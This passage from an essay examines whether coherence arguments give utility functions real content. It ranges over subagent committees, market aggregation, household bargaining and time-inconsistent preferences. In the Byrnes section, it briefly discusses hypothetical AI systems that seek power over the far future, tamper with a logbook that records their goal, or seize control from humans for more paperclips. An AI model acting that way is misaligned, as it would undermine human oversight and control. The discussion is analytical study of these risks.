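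Broome allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences are consistent if cowardice is a good reason for him to care which trip he turned down. Otherwise, we must count the two ways of staying at home as one outcome, and his preferences are circular. The same test excludes Shah's construction for the twitching robot, since nothing makes one twitch better than another.

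This limit suits a theory of how people ought to choose, but it is harder to use in a theory of how they do choose. People respond to many differences that give them no good reason for a preference, such as the last digits of a social security number. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. The distinction looks pointless to us, but the creature does make it and has no inner conflict to resolve. Its owner may want to correct it if it buys him a $15 ball that he wouldn't have bought for $13. Anyone predicting its purchases would have to treat Tuesdays differently from other days.

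A descriptive version of Broome's rule would let the observer draw any distinction between outcomes, as long as she draws it before seeing the choices she wants to explain. If she suspects that Knetsch's students were being polite, she can predict that they will swap more freely in private. This redescription could turn out to be wrong, unlike one invented afterwards to fit the choices.

### Short utility functions

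Another way to give the theory content is to require a simple utility function. A system that chooses between two options 100 times could produce 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns of choices. At most 2²⁰ utility functions can be written in 20 binary digits, and if we ignore ties, each fits only one pattern. A pattern picked at random therefore has at most one chance in 2⁸⁰ of fitting any of them, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. If a function that short does fit, it reflects a real regularity in the system's choices. Shah's function has to record what the system does in every case, so for an irregular pattern it is as long as the list of choices itself, and its perfect fit is not evidence of any such regularity.

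Whether a function is short depends on the language we write it in. "Prefers the cheaper ticket" is short for anyone who already has a word for price. A neural network might respond to a feature of its inputs that a person would need several pages to describe. An observer who looks only for functions that are simple in human terms could miss the one that fits the network's behaviour.

A simple utility function may also describe a system that isn't pursuing anything. Grace mentions a creature that always takes the option labelled "A". It maximises the number of times it picks A, which is about as simple as a utility function can be, but this function doesn't help us predict anything that the rule "always pick A" wouldn't. A utility function is more useful when it is shorter than the best direct description of the behaviour. For example, "wants to win" briefly describes a chess program, and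 it helps a spectator predict the outcome of a game even if she couldn't have predicted any of the moves.

### Looking inside

Grace answers Shah differently, by denying that coherence is a matter of behaviour alone. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. From outside, the two cars look the same. But the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off, so the difference between the couples helps us predict what happens next.

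By the same reasoning, a twitching creature might want something that its twitching doesn't achieve. Its behaviour is coherent under Shah's utility function, but the creature still has a reason to change, like the assistant program that overpaid for a gym membership. Grace adds that Shah's argument concerns only what is logically possible. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely, and few processes of reform would produce a creature that values one exact sequence of twitches.

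This reply gives the theory content again, but only for an observer who knows the system's internal preferences. Grace concedes that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference. The argument also doesn't apply to the traveller who prefers New York only when she comes from Washington if she is content with that pattern, because she then has no conflict to settle.

### Preferences about the future

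The remaining proposal defines an outcome as the state of the world after the agent has finished acting, and preferably long after. Byrnes contrasts preferences about such future states with preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. The pizza customer's going in circles is wasteful only if the customer's preferences are of the first kind.

With the restriction, an observer can again make some predictions without knowing what the agent wants. Byrnes compares three agents. The first always acts on its preferences about the world in ten years, and an observer could guess that it will try to gain power, because power helps to bring about most futures. The second acts on preferences about the next five seconds, and its behaviour would look much less goal-directed. The third cares only about what it is doing right now, and would not look goal-directed at all.

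Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to care at least partly about the distant future. He argues that a system has to reason from ends to means and adopt new subgoals in order to invent a technology or do original research. His later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), describes how training can push in this direction. A language model first learns to imitate human text. Developers may then train it on tasks whose answers a program can check, which rewards success by whatever means. In an example with invented numbers, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on checkable answers. Byrnes thought that models at the time still got most of their abilities from imitation, so on his account the pressure to care about results should grow as developers rely more on training with checkable answers.

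This is a reason to expect some preferences about the future, but it doesn't show that a capable system will have no others. Training that grades only results discourages habits that interfere with them, but it puts little pressure on habits that don't affect them. One of Byrnes's examples of a preference that isn't about the future is a preference for holding a fork in the left hand. People have many such preferences. Someone who enters a marathon usually wants to run the whole course, and would not be satisfied to wake up at the finish with a medal and a false memory of having run. Byrnes points out that humans have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines.

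The boundary between the two kinds can also be unclear, because the future contains records of the past. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens. An agent that cares only about the book's contents in 2050 would seem to care about everything that happens before then. Byrnes replied that it depends on whether the agent can tamper with the book. If it can, it will alter the entries and behave like any other agent that pursues a future state. If it can't, describing the agent as caring about history is more useful.

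Byrnes thinks a designer could combine both kinds of preference in one system. His example is an AI that rates each plan by whether it will lead to many paperclips and by whether humans will remain in control. The second standard concerns the whole course of the plan, because the AI could take power from people and later return it, leaving the final state much the same as if they had never lost it. An observer who assumed that this AI cared only about final states would expect it to seize power whenever that yielded a few more paperclips. The observer would be wrong if the second standard carried enough weight, even though the AI would be maximising a single score.

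## Markets and committees as systems without a single utility function

Byrnes's AI adds together its scores on two standards, so enough extra paperclips could outweigh a small loss of human control. A system can instead keep its standards separate and make a change only if the result is no worse by any of them. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* builds a general model on this idea, representing a system as a committee of utility maximisers, each able to veto any change.

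### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Suppose a pizza can have pepperoni, mushrooms, both or neither. One committee member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. We can write each pizza as a pair of utilities, with the pepperoni member's first:

plain cheese (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both (1, 1).

The committee accepts a swap if neither member's number falls and at least one rises. It will trade plain cheese for anything else, and will trade pepperoni or mushroom for a pizza with both. But it never trades pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because one member would lose. Nobody can drain money from it by leading it through a cycle of trades.

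The same method works for any preferences over a finite number of states, as long as they contain no cycles. For any two states that the system does not rank, there is a complete ranking that agrees with all of its preferences and puts the first state higher, and another that puts the second higher. If a committee has one member for each of these rankings, all the members will favour every swap the system accepts, and at least one will oppose every swap it refuses. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension of the preferences. It is 1 when a single ranking is enough and 2 for the pizzas above. It is 3 if the menu adds olives and the customer accepts exactly those swaps that add toppings without removing any.

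The order dimension is the smallest number of committee members needed to reproduce a system's preferences, which may differ from the number of parts the system actually has. Someone who refuses to swap any of a hundred pizzas for any other can be modelled as a committee of two members with exactly opposite rankings, but she may refuse simply because she has never thought about pizza. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Wentworth's result concerns the pattern of a system's choices. He also makes a bolder conjecture, that human behaviour approximates the choices of several maximisers negotiating within one person. One commenter objected that parts of a mind would more plausibly decide by majority. Another replied that only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree to it.

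The expected multi-utility theorem also uses several utility functions to represent gaps in an agent's preferences, but it lets the agent pick either of two options it cannot rank. Wentworth's committee keeps the option it already has when it cannot rank two options, so its choices depend on its history. He left extending the argument to path-dependent systems that face uncertainty as an open problem.

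### Alice and Bob's market

Wentworth's main real example is a financial market. The traders are the committee, and each can veto any trade that involves her own goods. Suppose a market has two traders, Alice and Bob, and two goods. If a trader owns p peppers and m mushrooms, the utilities are:

- Alice: (2/3) ln p + (1/3) ln m
- Bob: (1/3) ln p + (2/3) ln m

An extra mushroom is worth (1/3)/m to Alice, and an extra pepper is worth (2/3)/p. In a small trade, she will therefore give at most p/(2m) peppers per mushroom. Bob, who likes mushrooms more, will give at most 2p/m.

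Together they own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market as a whole will give an outsider at most half a pepper for a mushroom. If Bob owns nearly everything, it will give two. When they have finished trading with each other and Alice holds a share w of their combined wealth, the most the market will give is

(2 − w)/(1 + w) peppers,

which comes to exactly one pepper when they are equally rich.

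The price the outsider gets can depend on an earlier bet between Alice and Bob. Suppose each starts with 50 peppers and 50 mushrooms, Alice is 99% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. With these utilities, they will bet so heavily that the winner ends up with 99% of their combined wealth. After the bet is settled, the outsider offers one mushroom for one pepper. If it rained, the market will give at most 0.51 peppers for a mushroom, so it refuses. If it stayed dry, the market will give up to 1.97, so it accepts. The market held 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms in both cases, so a utility function over totals would have to rank 99 peppers and 101 mushrooms both below and above 100 of each.

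Wentworth calls markets inexploitable, but the outsider could profit from this one if wealth shifted from Alice to Bob. He could buy a mushroom for 0.6 peppers before the shift and sell it back for 1.8 afterwards. The market would lose 1.2 peppers, even though its traders accepted only trades they liked. A trader inside the market who foresaw the shift could buy mushrooms first and take the profit herself, so the market is safe from this kind of loss only if its members are good at predicting changes in its hidden state.

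### What economists have proved

Economists have long asked when a crowd of consumers acts like one. They call the imagined single consumer a representative agent, and many models of whole economies rely on one. In 1953 William Gorman found the condition under which the distribution of income makes no difference to total demand. At any given prices P, the quantities that person i buys with income yᵢ must take the form

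Xᵢ = αᵢ(P) + β(P)·yᵢ.

People may differ in αᵢ, the part of their spending that doesn't depend on income, but β must be the same for everyone, so everyone would spend an extra dollar on the same goods. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition because she spends two thirds of any extra wealth on peppers and he spends one third.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, considers the conditions under which a market behaves like a single consumer so special that few economists would find them plausible. He also explains a more damaging result, established in the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, about excess demand, the amount people want to hold at given prices minus the amount they already own. Three properties of an ordinary consumer's excess demand carry over to the total for a market. It changes without jumps as prices change.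 Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. And it depends only on relative prices. No other properties carry over, because for any function with these three, some collection of ordinary consumers has a total excess demand that matches it, provided no price is too close to zero. A market can therefore take bundle x when it could have had y, and later take y when it could have had x, which no textbook consumer would do.

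A more favourable result comes from Constantinides (1982), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation*. Give each person i a weight λᵢ and define the group's utility for a total bundle X as the highest weighted sum of individual utilities that anyone could reach by dividing X among them:

V(X, λ) = max Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ(Xᵢ), where the Xᵢ add up to X.

If markets are complete, meaning that people can insure in advance against every possible event, some fixed set of weights makes V behave as the utility function of a representative agent. For Alice and Bob, with weights λ and 1 − λ, it works out as

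V = ((1 + λ)/3) ln p + ((2 − λ)/3) ln m + a constant,

where p and m are now the totals and λ is Alice's share of the wealth. So their market does have a utility function over peppers and mushrooms as long as her share stays the same. Maliar and Maliar (2005), in *An Analytical Construction of Constantinides' Social Utility Function*, stress that the representative stands for the economy at only one set of weights. The weights affect its attitude to risk as well as its tastes. In complete markets they don't change over time, but John Cochrane's *aggregation notes* point out that a group is more cautious if its cautious members weigh more.

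This doesn't contradict Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu. They let prices vary while people keep the same possessions, so a rise in the price of mushrooms makes mushroom owners richer and changes the weights. Constantinides keeps the weights fixed. His result also requires people to agree about probabilities, which Alice and Bob do not. Their bet sets λ to 0.99 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't, so their representative's taste for mushrooms would have to depend on the weather.

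A representative agent can fit a market and still be misleading. Kirman cites a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe in which a new rule about buying shares on credit affects only some investors, and a representative agent fitted to the market before the rule no longer matches it afterwards. He also describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative's choices always match the group's combined choices, yet it prefers one situation to another when every person it represents prefers the reverse. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice, since *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* describes the known examples as fragile.

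An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy in which people can neither insure against every risk nor freely vary their working hours. Explaining its total employment and consumption as one household's decisions would require a utility function that shifted over time or had an implausible shape. Economists often run into the same difficulty with American data.

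Much of this literature addresses a narrower question than Wentworth's. For example, Jackson and Yariv find in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive. That excludes most realistic populations, but a market without such a representative could still have a consistent ordering of a different kind. The best reason to expect one is Constantinides's result, which depends on complete insurance and shared beliefs.

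### Couples and people who live alone

Economists can directly test whether a household acts as if it has a single utility function by comparing people who shop alone with people who shop as a pair. If a household has such a function, its responses to different price changes must match in a specific way. If the price of bread rises by a penny and the household receives just enough money to make up for it, the change in how much wine it buys must equal the change in how much bread it buys after a compensated penny rise in the price of wine. Economists collect these compensated responses in a table called the Slutsky matrix, which must be symmetric if there is a single utility function.

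Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, modelled couples whose partners have different tastes. They assumed only that a couple's decisions are efficient, so that neither partner could do better without the other doing worse. Such a couple acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of two utilities, but the weights may depend on prices and incomes. A price change can therefore also affect what the couple buys by shifting the balance of power between the partners. Because a single number describes that balance, the couple's price responses can differ from the symmetric pattern implied by a single utility function only by a matrix of rank one.

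Using Canadian spending surveys, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. The couples' purchases did fit the weaker condition. We would expect these results if individuals came close to having a single utility function and couples did not. But the surveys covered different households each year, so the test assumes that households of the same type have similar tastes. The failure to reject symmetry for single people is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a test can miss violations.

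Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, used Dutch, Russian and Spanish data to test whether people have the same preferences alone and in a couple, and rejected the hypothesis. A couple may therefore be more than two single people with a rule for settling disputes. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026), in *Individual-Level Inequality*, still present the model of several people with separate preferences as the coherent way to study household decisions. They show that data on whole households hide large differences in how members divide money and time.

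### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth later came to think his argument for committees was wrong. The AI researcher Nate Soares had objected that traders who can veto each other's trades miss gains. Suppose an outsider offers Bob two mushrooms in exchange for one of Alice's peppers, and Alice refuses. The outsider then offers Alice three peppers in exchange for two of Bob's mushrooms, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both offers, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have broken even, and she could have given him one of hers. Soares expected capable traders to make such deals.

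Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, developed this objection into an argument that the members of a committee have an incentive to turn it into a single utility maximiser. Their example has two people, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap:

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
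| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee therefore has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two, as in the example of the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will receive at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 0.4 chance that someone offers them anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is a 0.8 chance that someone offers them pepperoni. If both can veto trades, they keep what they start with, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5.

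Before they know which pizza they will get, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on anchovy, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his on pepperoni. The chance of moving from mushroom to anchovy is now 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance of moving from anchovy to pepperoni is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. The chance of ending up with each pizza changes as follows:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
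|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| With the contract | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The contract shifts some of the probability of mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy, the pizza they disagree about, unchanged. Each of them gains 0.2 in expected utility. The coin toss matters because if David always gave up his veto, his expected utility would be 2.0, the same as without the contract, and he would have no reason to sign.

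Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever preferences contain this pattern, and that preferences without it fit a utility function. If they are right, any committee that isn't yet a utility maximiser can still sign such a contract. In the example, if the coin toss binds David, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it doesn't, the committee still won't swap pepperoni and anchovy for each other, but with only five pizzas we can treat that as a tie. We could test this by offering a slightly better anchovy pizza, which the committee would accept in exchange for pepperoni if the two were really tied.

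### Whether the contract is needed

Thornley replied that the argument assumes the committee is short-sighted and judges each swap by comparing the new pizza with the one it has. An agent that looks ahead can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, just as the woman with the egg could go through the album to reach the egg and a dollar, so it gets the benefit of the contract without signing one. If it doesn't know about the second swap, it misses the pepperoni but never finds out, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

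In the worked example there is only one offer, so looking ahead through a series of swaps doesn't help. But a single agent with both David's and John's values could compare whole plans before it knew which pizza it would get. Refusing every swap is worse by both sets of values than the contract's plan, so the agent would choose that plan, and could later carry it out without acting against any preference. Petersen's proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* were partly a reply to Wentworth and Lorell.

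*Why Not Subagents?* anticipates the complaint about short-sightedness, replying that a trader's preferences may have been set in advance by something that wasn't short-sighted, such as a designer, evolution or a training process. Thornley accepts that such a process could fill the gaps in those preferences, but points out that the usual argument is different, because it has a capable agent notice its own losses and reform itself. He adds that filling a gap doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would later lead to an improved version of A. In the other, choosing A would later lead to an improved version of B. Whichever option the designer makes it choose, the agent misses an improvement half the time.

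### Beliefs, promises and bargaining

Thornley's reply works best for a single agent. David and John are separate people, and John is worse off whenever they actually swap mushroom for anchovy, so he needs a reason to sign the contract and another to honour it.

John may not sign if he and David disagree about how likely each offer is. Suppose John thinks that the two offers are equally likely, while David thinks that pepperoni offers are eight times as common as anchovy offers. David will then want John to be more than four times as likely as David to give up his veto, but John will agree to be less than twice as likely, so no contract of this form suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree could also bet on the offers, which might make a deal possible. But a bet can also shift power within the group, as it did for Alice and Bob.

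If they do sign, John may break his promise once he sees a mushroom pizza. A court could enforce such a contract against a company, but nobody can enforce John's promise, and organs that compete for energy, such as the pancreas and the brain, cannot make contracts. Marriages seem to fall in between. In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) tested how far American couples keep to earlier agreements by measuring how their working hours respond to news about wages. Under full commitment, news would not change the balance of power between partners, and under no commitment, only current news would change it. Under limited commitment, partners renegotiate when one of them would otherwise do better to leave, so old news still affects how they share things today. The data supported limited commitment and ruled out both extremes. Two couples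 with the same wages and prices may therefore behave differently because of what happened years ago, which is path dependence of the kind Wentworth first described.

David and John also have to agree on how to share the gain. If David gives up his veto with probability t, and John always gives up his, David gains 0.4 − 0.4t and John gains 0.8t − 0.2. Both gain for any t between 0.25 and 1, but David prefers a lower t and John a higher one. Either could hold out for a better deal until the pizza arrives, and then both would lose. *Why Not Subagents?* names this kind of breakdown as the main exception to its conclusion.

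Even families can miss gains that all their members could share. In the 1990s, Christopher Udry found that farm households in Burkina Faso put more labour and manure into plots controlled by men than into similar plots controlled by women. They could have grown more food in total by spreading these inputs more evenly, then shared the surplus. By contrast, François Bourguignon and colleagues studied French households' spending and found no evidence of inefficiency.

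Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a market has no representative agent, its members could gain from new contracts, and whoever arranged them could charge a fee. They challenge economists to explain why nobody has got rich this way. Part of the reason may be that the contracts cost more to find, explain and enforce than they are worth. The incentive to complete a group's preferences is real, but it should have the most effect where members understand each other's aims, have the same expectations and can enforce promises.

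### Adding up the members' utilities

If a group does become a single utility maximiser, a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 restricts what it can maximise. Suppose that the group and all its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that they all use the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, U = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ, apart from an arbitrary constant. The theorem does not fix the weights, so the members still have to bargain over them.

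If David and John have equal weights, mushroom scores 3, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5, so the group always swaps anchovy for pepperoni and David gains nothing overall. To justify the coin toss in their contract, we have to give David twice John's weight. Mushroom then scores 4, and anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7, so the group can toss a coin between them. But if the pepperoni became even slightly tastier, a maximiser with those weights would always take it, and David would lose most of what he had bargained for.

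The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes this fragility as a sign that groups of maximisers should not become maximisers themselves. In 2025 he gave the example of two agents whose utilities both rise in proportion to how much cake they get. If the group maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, all the cake goes to the agent with more weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent to who gets it, and a tiny bribe could decide the outcome. The two agents could toss a coin, but the loser would then have a reason to back out. Each could also lie about its utilities to get a better deal.

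Ngo suggests that the members of a group should bargain over a method of making decisions instead of a utility function, since they can't foresee every decision they will face. The method should give no member a reason to lie. When two people share a cake, for instance, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. For larger groups, he proposes combining prediction markets, auctions and votes. Such a group need not have goals beyond those of its members.

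Critics answered that Ngo's cake example makes maximising a weighted sum of utilities look worse than it is. An agent whose utility is proportional to the amount of cake it gets would trade a guaranteed amount for an even chance of slightly more than twice that amount. Two such agents, before they know whose cake will be cheaper to make, therefore both gain in expectation by agreeing to give all the cake to the one whose cake turns out cheaper. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, maximising a weighted sum will usually divide the cake between them. More generally, if a group's members share the same beliefs and no other plan would make one of them better off without making another worse off, their plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that such deals encourage members to exaggerate their costs, and to defect once they learn that they will get nothing.

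The critics are right about groups whose members can trust each other and agree about probabilities. When members disagree about probabilities, even an efficient plan may not give each member a fixed weight. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that such a plan gives more weight over time to members whose predictions turn out well, much as the weather moved wealth between Alice and Bob. Ngo calls his own alternative vague and tentative, but it makes a different prediction about a group that settles disputes by tossing a coin. If someone slightly improves one of the two options, a group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities should stop tossing and take that option, while a coalition that values the fairness of the toss may keep tossing.

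## Preferences that change over time

A group's choices can shift when power moves between its members, but a single person's choices can shift too. Suppose a woman asks a colleague on Monday to bring her an apple on Friday, then on Friday asks for crisps instead. Her preferences seem to have changed, but there are at least four explanations, and a fixed utility function can accommodate only some of them.

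She may have learned something new, such as that the apples are bruised. Her utilities for a sound apple, a bruised apple and a bag of crisps can be the same as on Monday, with only her probabilities changed. Expected utility theory allows for that.

She may be in a different bodily state on Friday. If she is hungrier than usual, a fixed utility function can count "crisps when hungry" and "crisps when full" as separate outcomes. But then her order on Monday should have depended on how hungry she expected to be on Friday, not on how hungry she was when she ordered.

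She may have known all about the apples, predicted her hunger exactly, and preferred the apple until Friday, when she switched to the crisps. No fixed utility function over Friday's snacks fits this reversal, because it would have to rank the same apple both above and below the same crisps. An observer could treat each snack as a different outcome depending on the day she chooses it, just as we can treat New York as a different outcome depending on the traveller's route, but then he could infer nothing about her choices on Friday from her choices on Monday.

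A person who values her health for its own sake on Monday may have stopped caring about it by Friday. Unless some deeper and more stable preference explains the change, we need one utility function for Monday and another for Friday.

### Plans that people abandon

The economist Robert Strotz gave the classic analysis of reversals that come with the approach of a date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan will later carry it out, if her circumstances turn out exactly as she expected. At time τ, she values a plan at

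Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is what she consumes at date t, u is the satisfaction she gets from it, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. Strotz separated two reasons for caring about a date. Someone might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, which is a fact about the date and belongs in u. He might also care more about it as it gets closer, and that effect belongs in λ.

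Strotz proved that a person will keep to her plan at every later date only if the weight λ(t) she gives to an outcome t years away equals kᵗ for some constant k, so that each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958, for example, is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. With any other weights, the ratio between two dates changes as they approach, and she will generally want to revise the plan, which economists call time inconsistency.

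Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give a numerical example. A person gives full weight to the present period and half weight to every later one. A healthy option yields 25 when she gets it and 200 in the next period. An unhealthy one yields 100 in each. If she can have either now, their values are

healthy: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125

unhealthy: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

If both options are one period away, all the amounts get half weight, and the healthy option has the higher value, 112.5 against 100. So she plans to eat well but doesn't do so when the time comes.

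Someone who fails to notice this pattern in herself keeps abandoning her plans. Strotz thought that someone who does notice it has two strategies. She can limit herself to plans that she will carry out, or she can commit herself in advance, even if that means giving something up. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have had it in nine and earned interest. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". A person's preferences at any one moment may satisfy every axiom, but no single ranking of dated outcomes matches her preferences at every moment.

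### Consistent people in an inconsistent group

A group can be time inconsistent even if every member discounts the future at a constant rate. Suppose two people share whatever they receive and value it in proportion to its size. One multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each year of delay and the other by 0.5. They give their views equal weight and choose whatever has the higher average value. Offered 10 now or 13 next year, they compare

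10 now: 10

13 next year: 13 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 9.1

and take the 10. Offered 10 in year 10 or 13 in year 11, they compare

10 in year 10: 10 × (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰)/2 = 1.75

13 in year 11: 13 × (0.9¹¹ + 0.5¹¹)/2 = 2.04

and choose to wait for the 13. When year 10 arrives, they are back at the original choice, 10 against 9.1, and they change their minds.

The patient member always prefers 13 a year later, and the impatient member always prefers the 10. From ten years away, the impatient member hardly cares what happens, so the patient one effectively decides. Once the reward is close, the impatient member cares a great deal, and the group switches to preferring the 10. An outsider could profit from this reversal by charging a small fee today to exchange the group's claim on 10 in year 10 for a claim on 13 in year 11, and a second fee in year 10 to reverse the exchange.

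In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv prove that if people who share a stream of consumption differ at all in how they discount the future, every method of combining their utility functions is time inconsistent, unless it lets one person dictate or passes up changes that would benefit everyone. In their laboratory experiment, people made such decisions for others. Three quarters of them showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. An earlier version, *Collective Time Preferences*, applies the theorem to a single decision maker with several "personalities". If these differ in patience and none of them dictates, she will be time inconsistent too.

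*Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. Time consistency means that a plan that is best at one date is still best at later dates. Time invariance means that preferences stay the same when all dates shift by the same amount. A person who discounts at a constant rate has both, but a group may have to choose between them. Our pair could stay consistent by keeping the weights implicit in their first plan. In year 10 the patient member's view would count about 350 times as much as the other's (0.9¹⁰ against 0.5¹⁰), and they would wait for the 13 as planned. One fixed utility function over dated rewards would describe them throughout. However, the impatient member would have to accept almost no say for the rest of their time together, and the evidence on American couples suggests that partners renegotiate when an old agreement suits one of them badly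 enough.

### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each employee chose a snack to receive a week later. They made the choice either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of the same two times of day. Each of the four combinations had 50 people.

| When they chose | When the snack would arrive | Chose an unhealthy snack for next week |
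|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% |
| Full | Full | 26% |

When people chose a snack in advance, those who expected to be hungry when it arrived chose crisps and chocolate more often, as a fixed utility function that takes account of hunger would predict. But their hunger at the time of choosing also changed the share who chose these snacks by about 20 percentage points, even though that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived. A fixed utility function can't explain this unless people were bad at predicting what they would want.

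A week later the experimenters returned and let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, 62% to 82% of those who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy. Hardly anyone switched the other way. In the group that was full on both occasions, the share taking unhealthy snacks rose from 26% to about 70%. Their hunger had not changed, so hunger does not explain the rise, and random indecision would have produced switching in both directions. Some may have ordered something healthy at first to impress a stranger, but a pull towards immediate pleasure fits the whole pattern better.

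Even if people's small choices vary, their attitudes to risk and delay could be steady over longer periods. In 2015 Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger reported on people in Boston who had chosen between earlier and later payments in two successive years. The overall distribution of patience hardly changed. Individuals' answers were correlated from one year to the next, though far from perfectly, and the changes were unrelated to changes in income, employment or family. In 2016 Anika Josef and colleagues found, using a long-running German survey, that people's ranking by willingness to take risks was moderately stable over the years, while willingness tended to fall with age. Both studies are consistent with using a fixed utility function as a rough description of a person's preferences over a year or two. It is hard to tell from either study how much of the remaining change is real, because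 a person with perfectly stable preferences will still answer somewhat differently each time.

### Does choosing change what people like?

That difficulty undermined half a century of research on whether people's choices alter their preferences. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household goods, choose between two of them, and rate them again. Ratings usually rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists concluded that people adjust their preferences to justify their decisions.

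*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone hastily ranks one art print seventh and another ninth, though she prefers the one she ranked ninth. If she has to choose between them, she will probably choose that print, and she will probably place it higher when she ranks the prints again with more care. The higher ranking reflects a preference she had before she chose, which her first ranking missed.

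To test this, they asked 80 students to rank 15 prints twice and to choose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students made this choice before ranking the prints again, and in their second ranking the chosen and rejected prints had moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half did the second ranking before they knew they would have to choose, and the prints they later chose and rejected had moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

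Chen and Risen supported this with a theorem, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated. Chen and Risen's objection to the experiments was sound enough that other researchers redesigned their studies, and the redesigned studies did find an effect. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants, and estimated that choosing shifts preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that unpublished null results explained the effect. Chen and Risen's own experiment, with 40 people in each group, was too small to rule out an effect of about that size.

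So choosing does seem to change what people like, though by less than the older experiments implied. This makes it harder to measure a utility function through a series of choices, since each choice may slightly alter the preferences that the next one is meant to reveal.

### Constant tastes and changing skills

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defend fixed preferences by proposing that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They can do this because they assume that people ultimately value what their households produce with purchases, time and skill, rather than the purchases themselves.

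One of Stigler and Becker's examples is that people tend to want more good music the more of it they hear. In their account, a listener values music appreciation, which she produces from her listening time and the skill she has built up by listening before. If an hour gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, and an hour of her time is worth $12, the price of a unit falls from $12 to $4 as she gains experience. She enjoys more of it because it has become cheaper, just as she might eat more strawberries in June, when their price drops.

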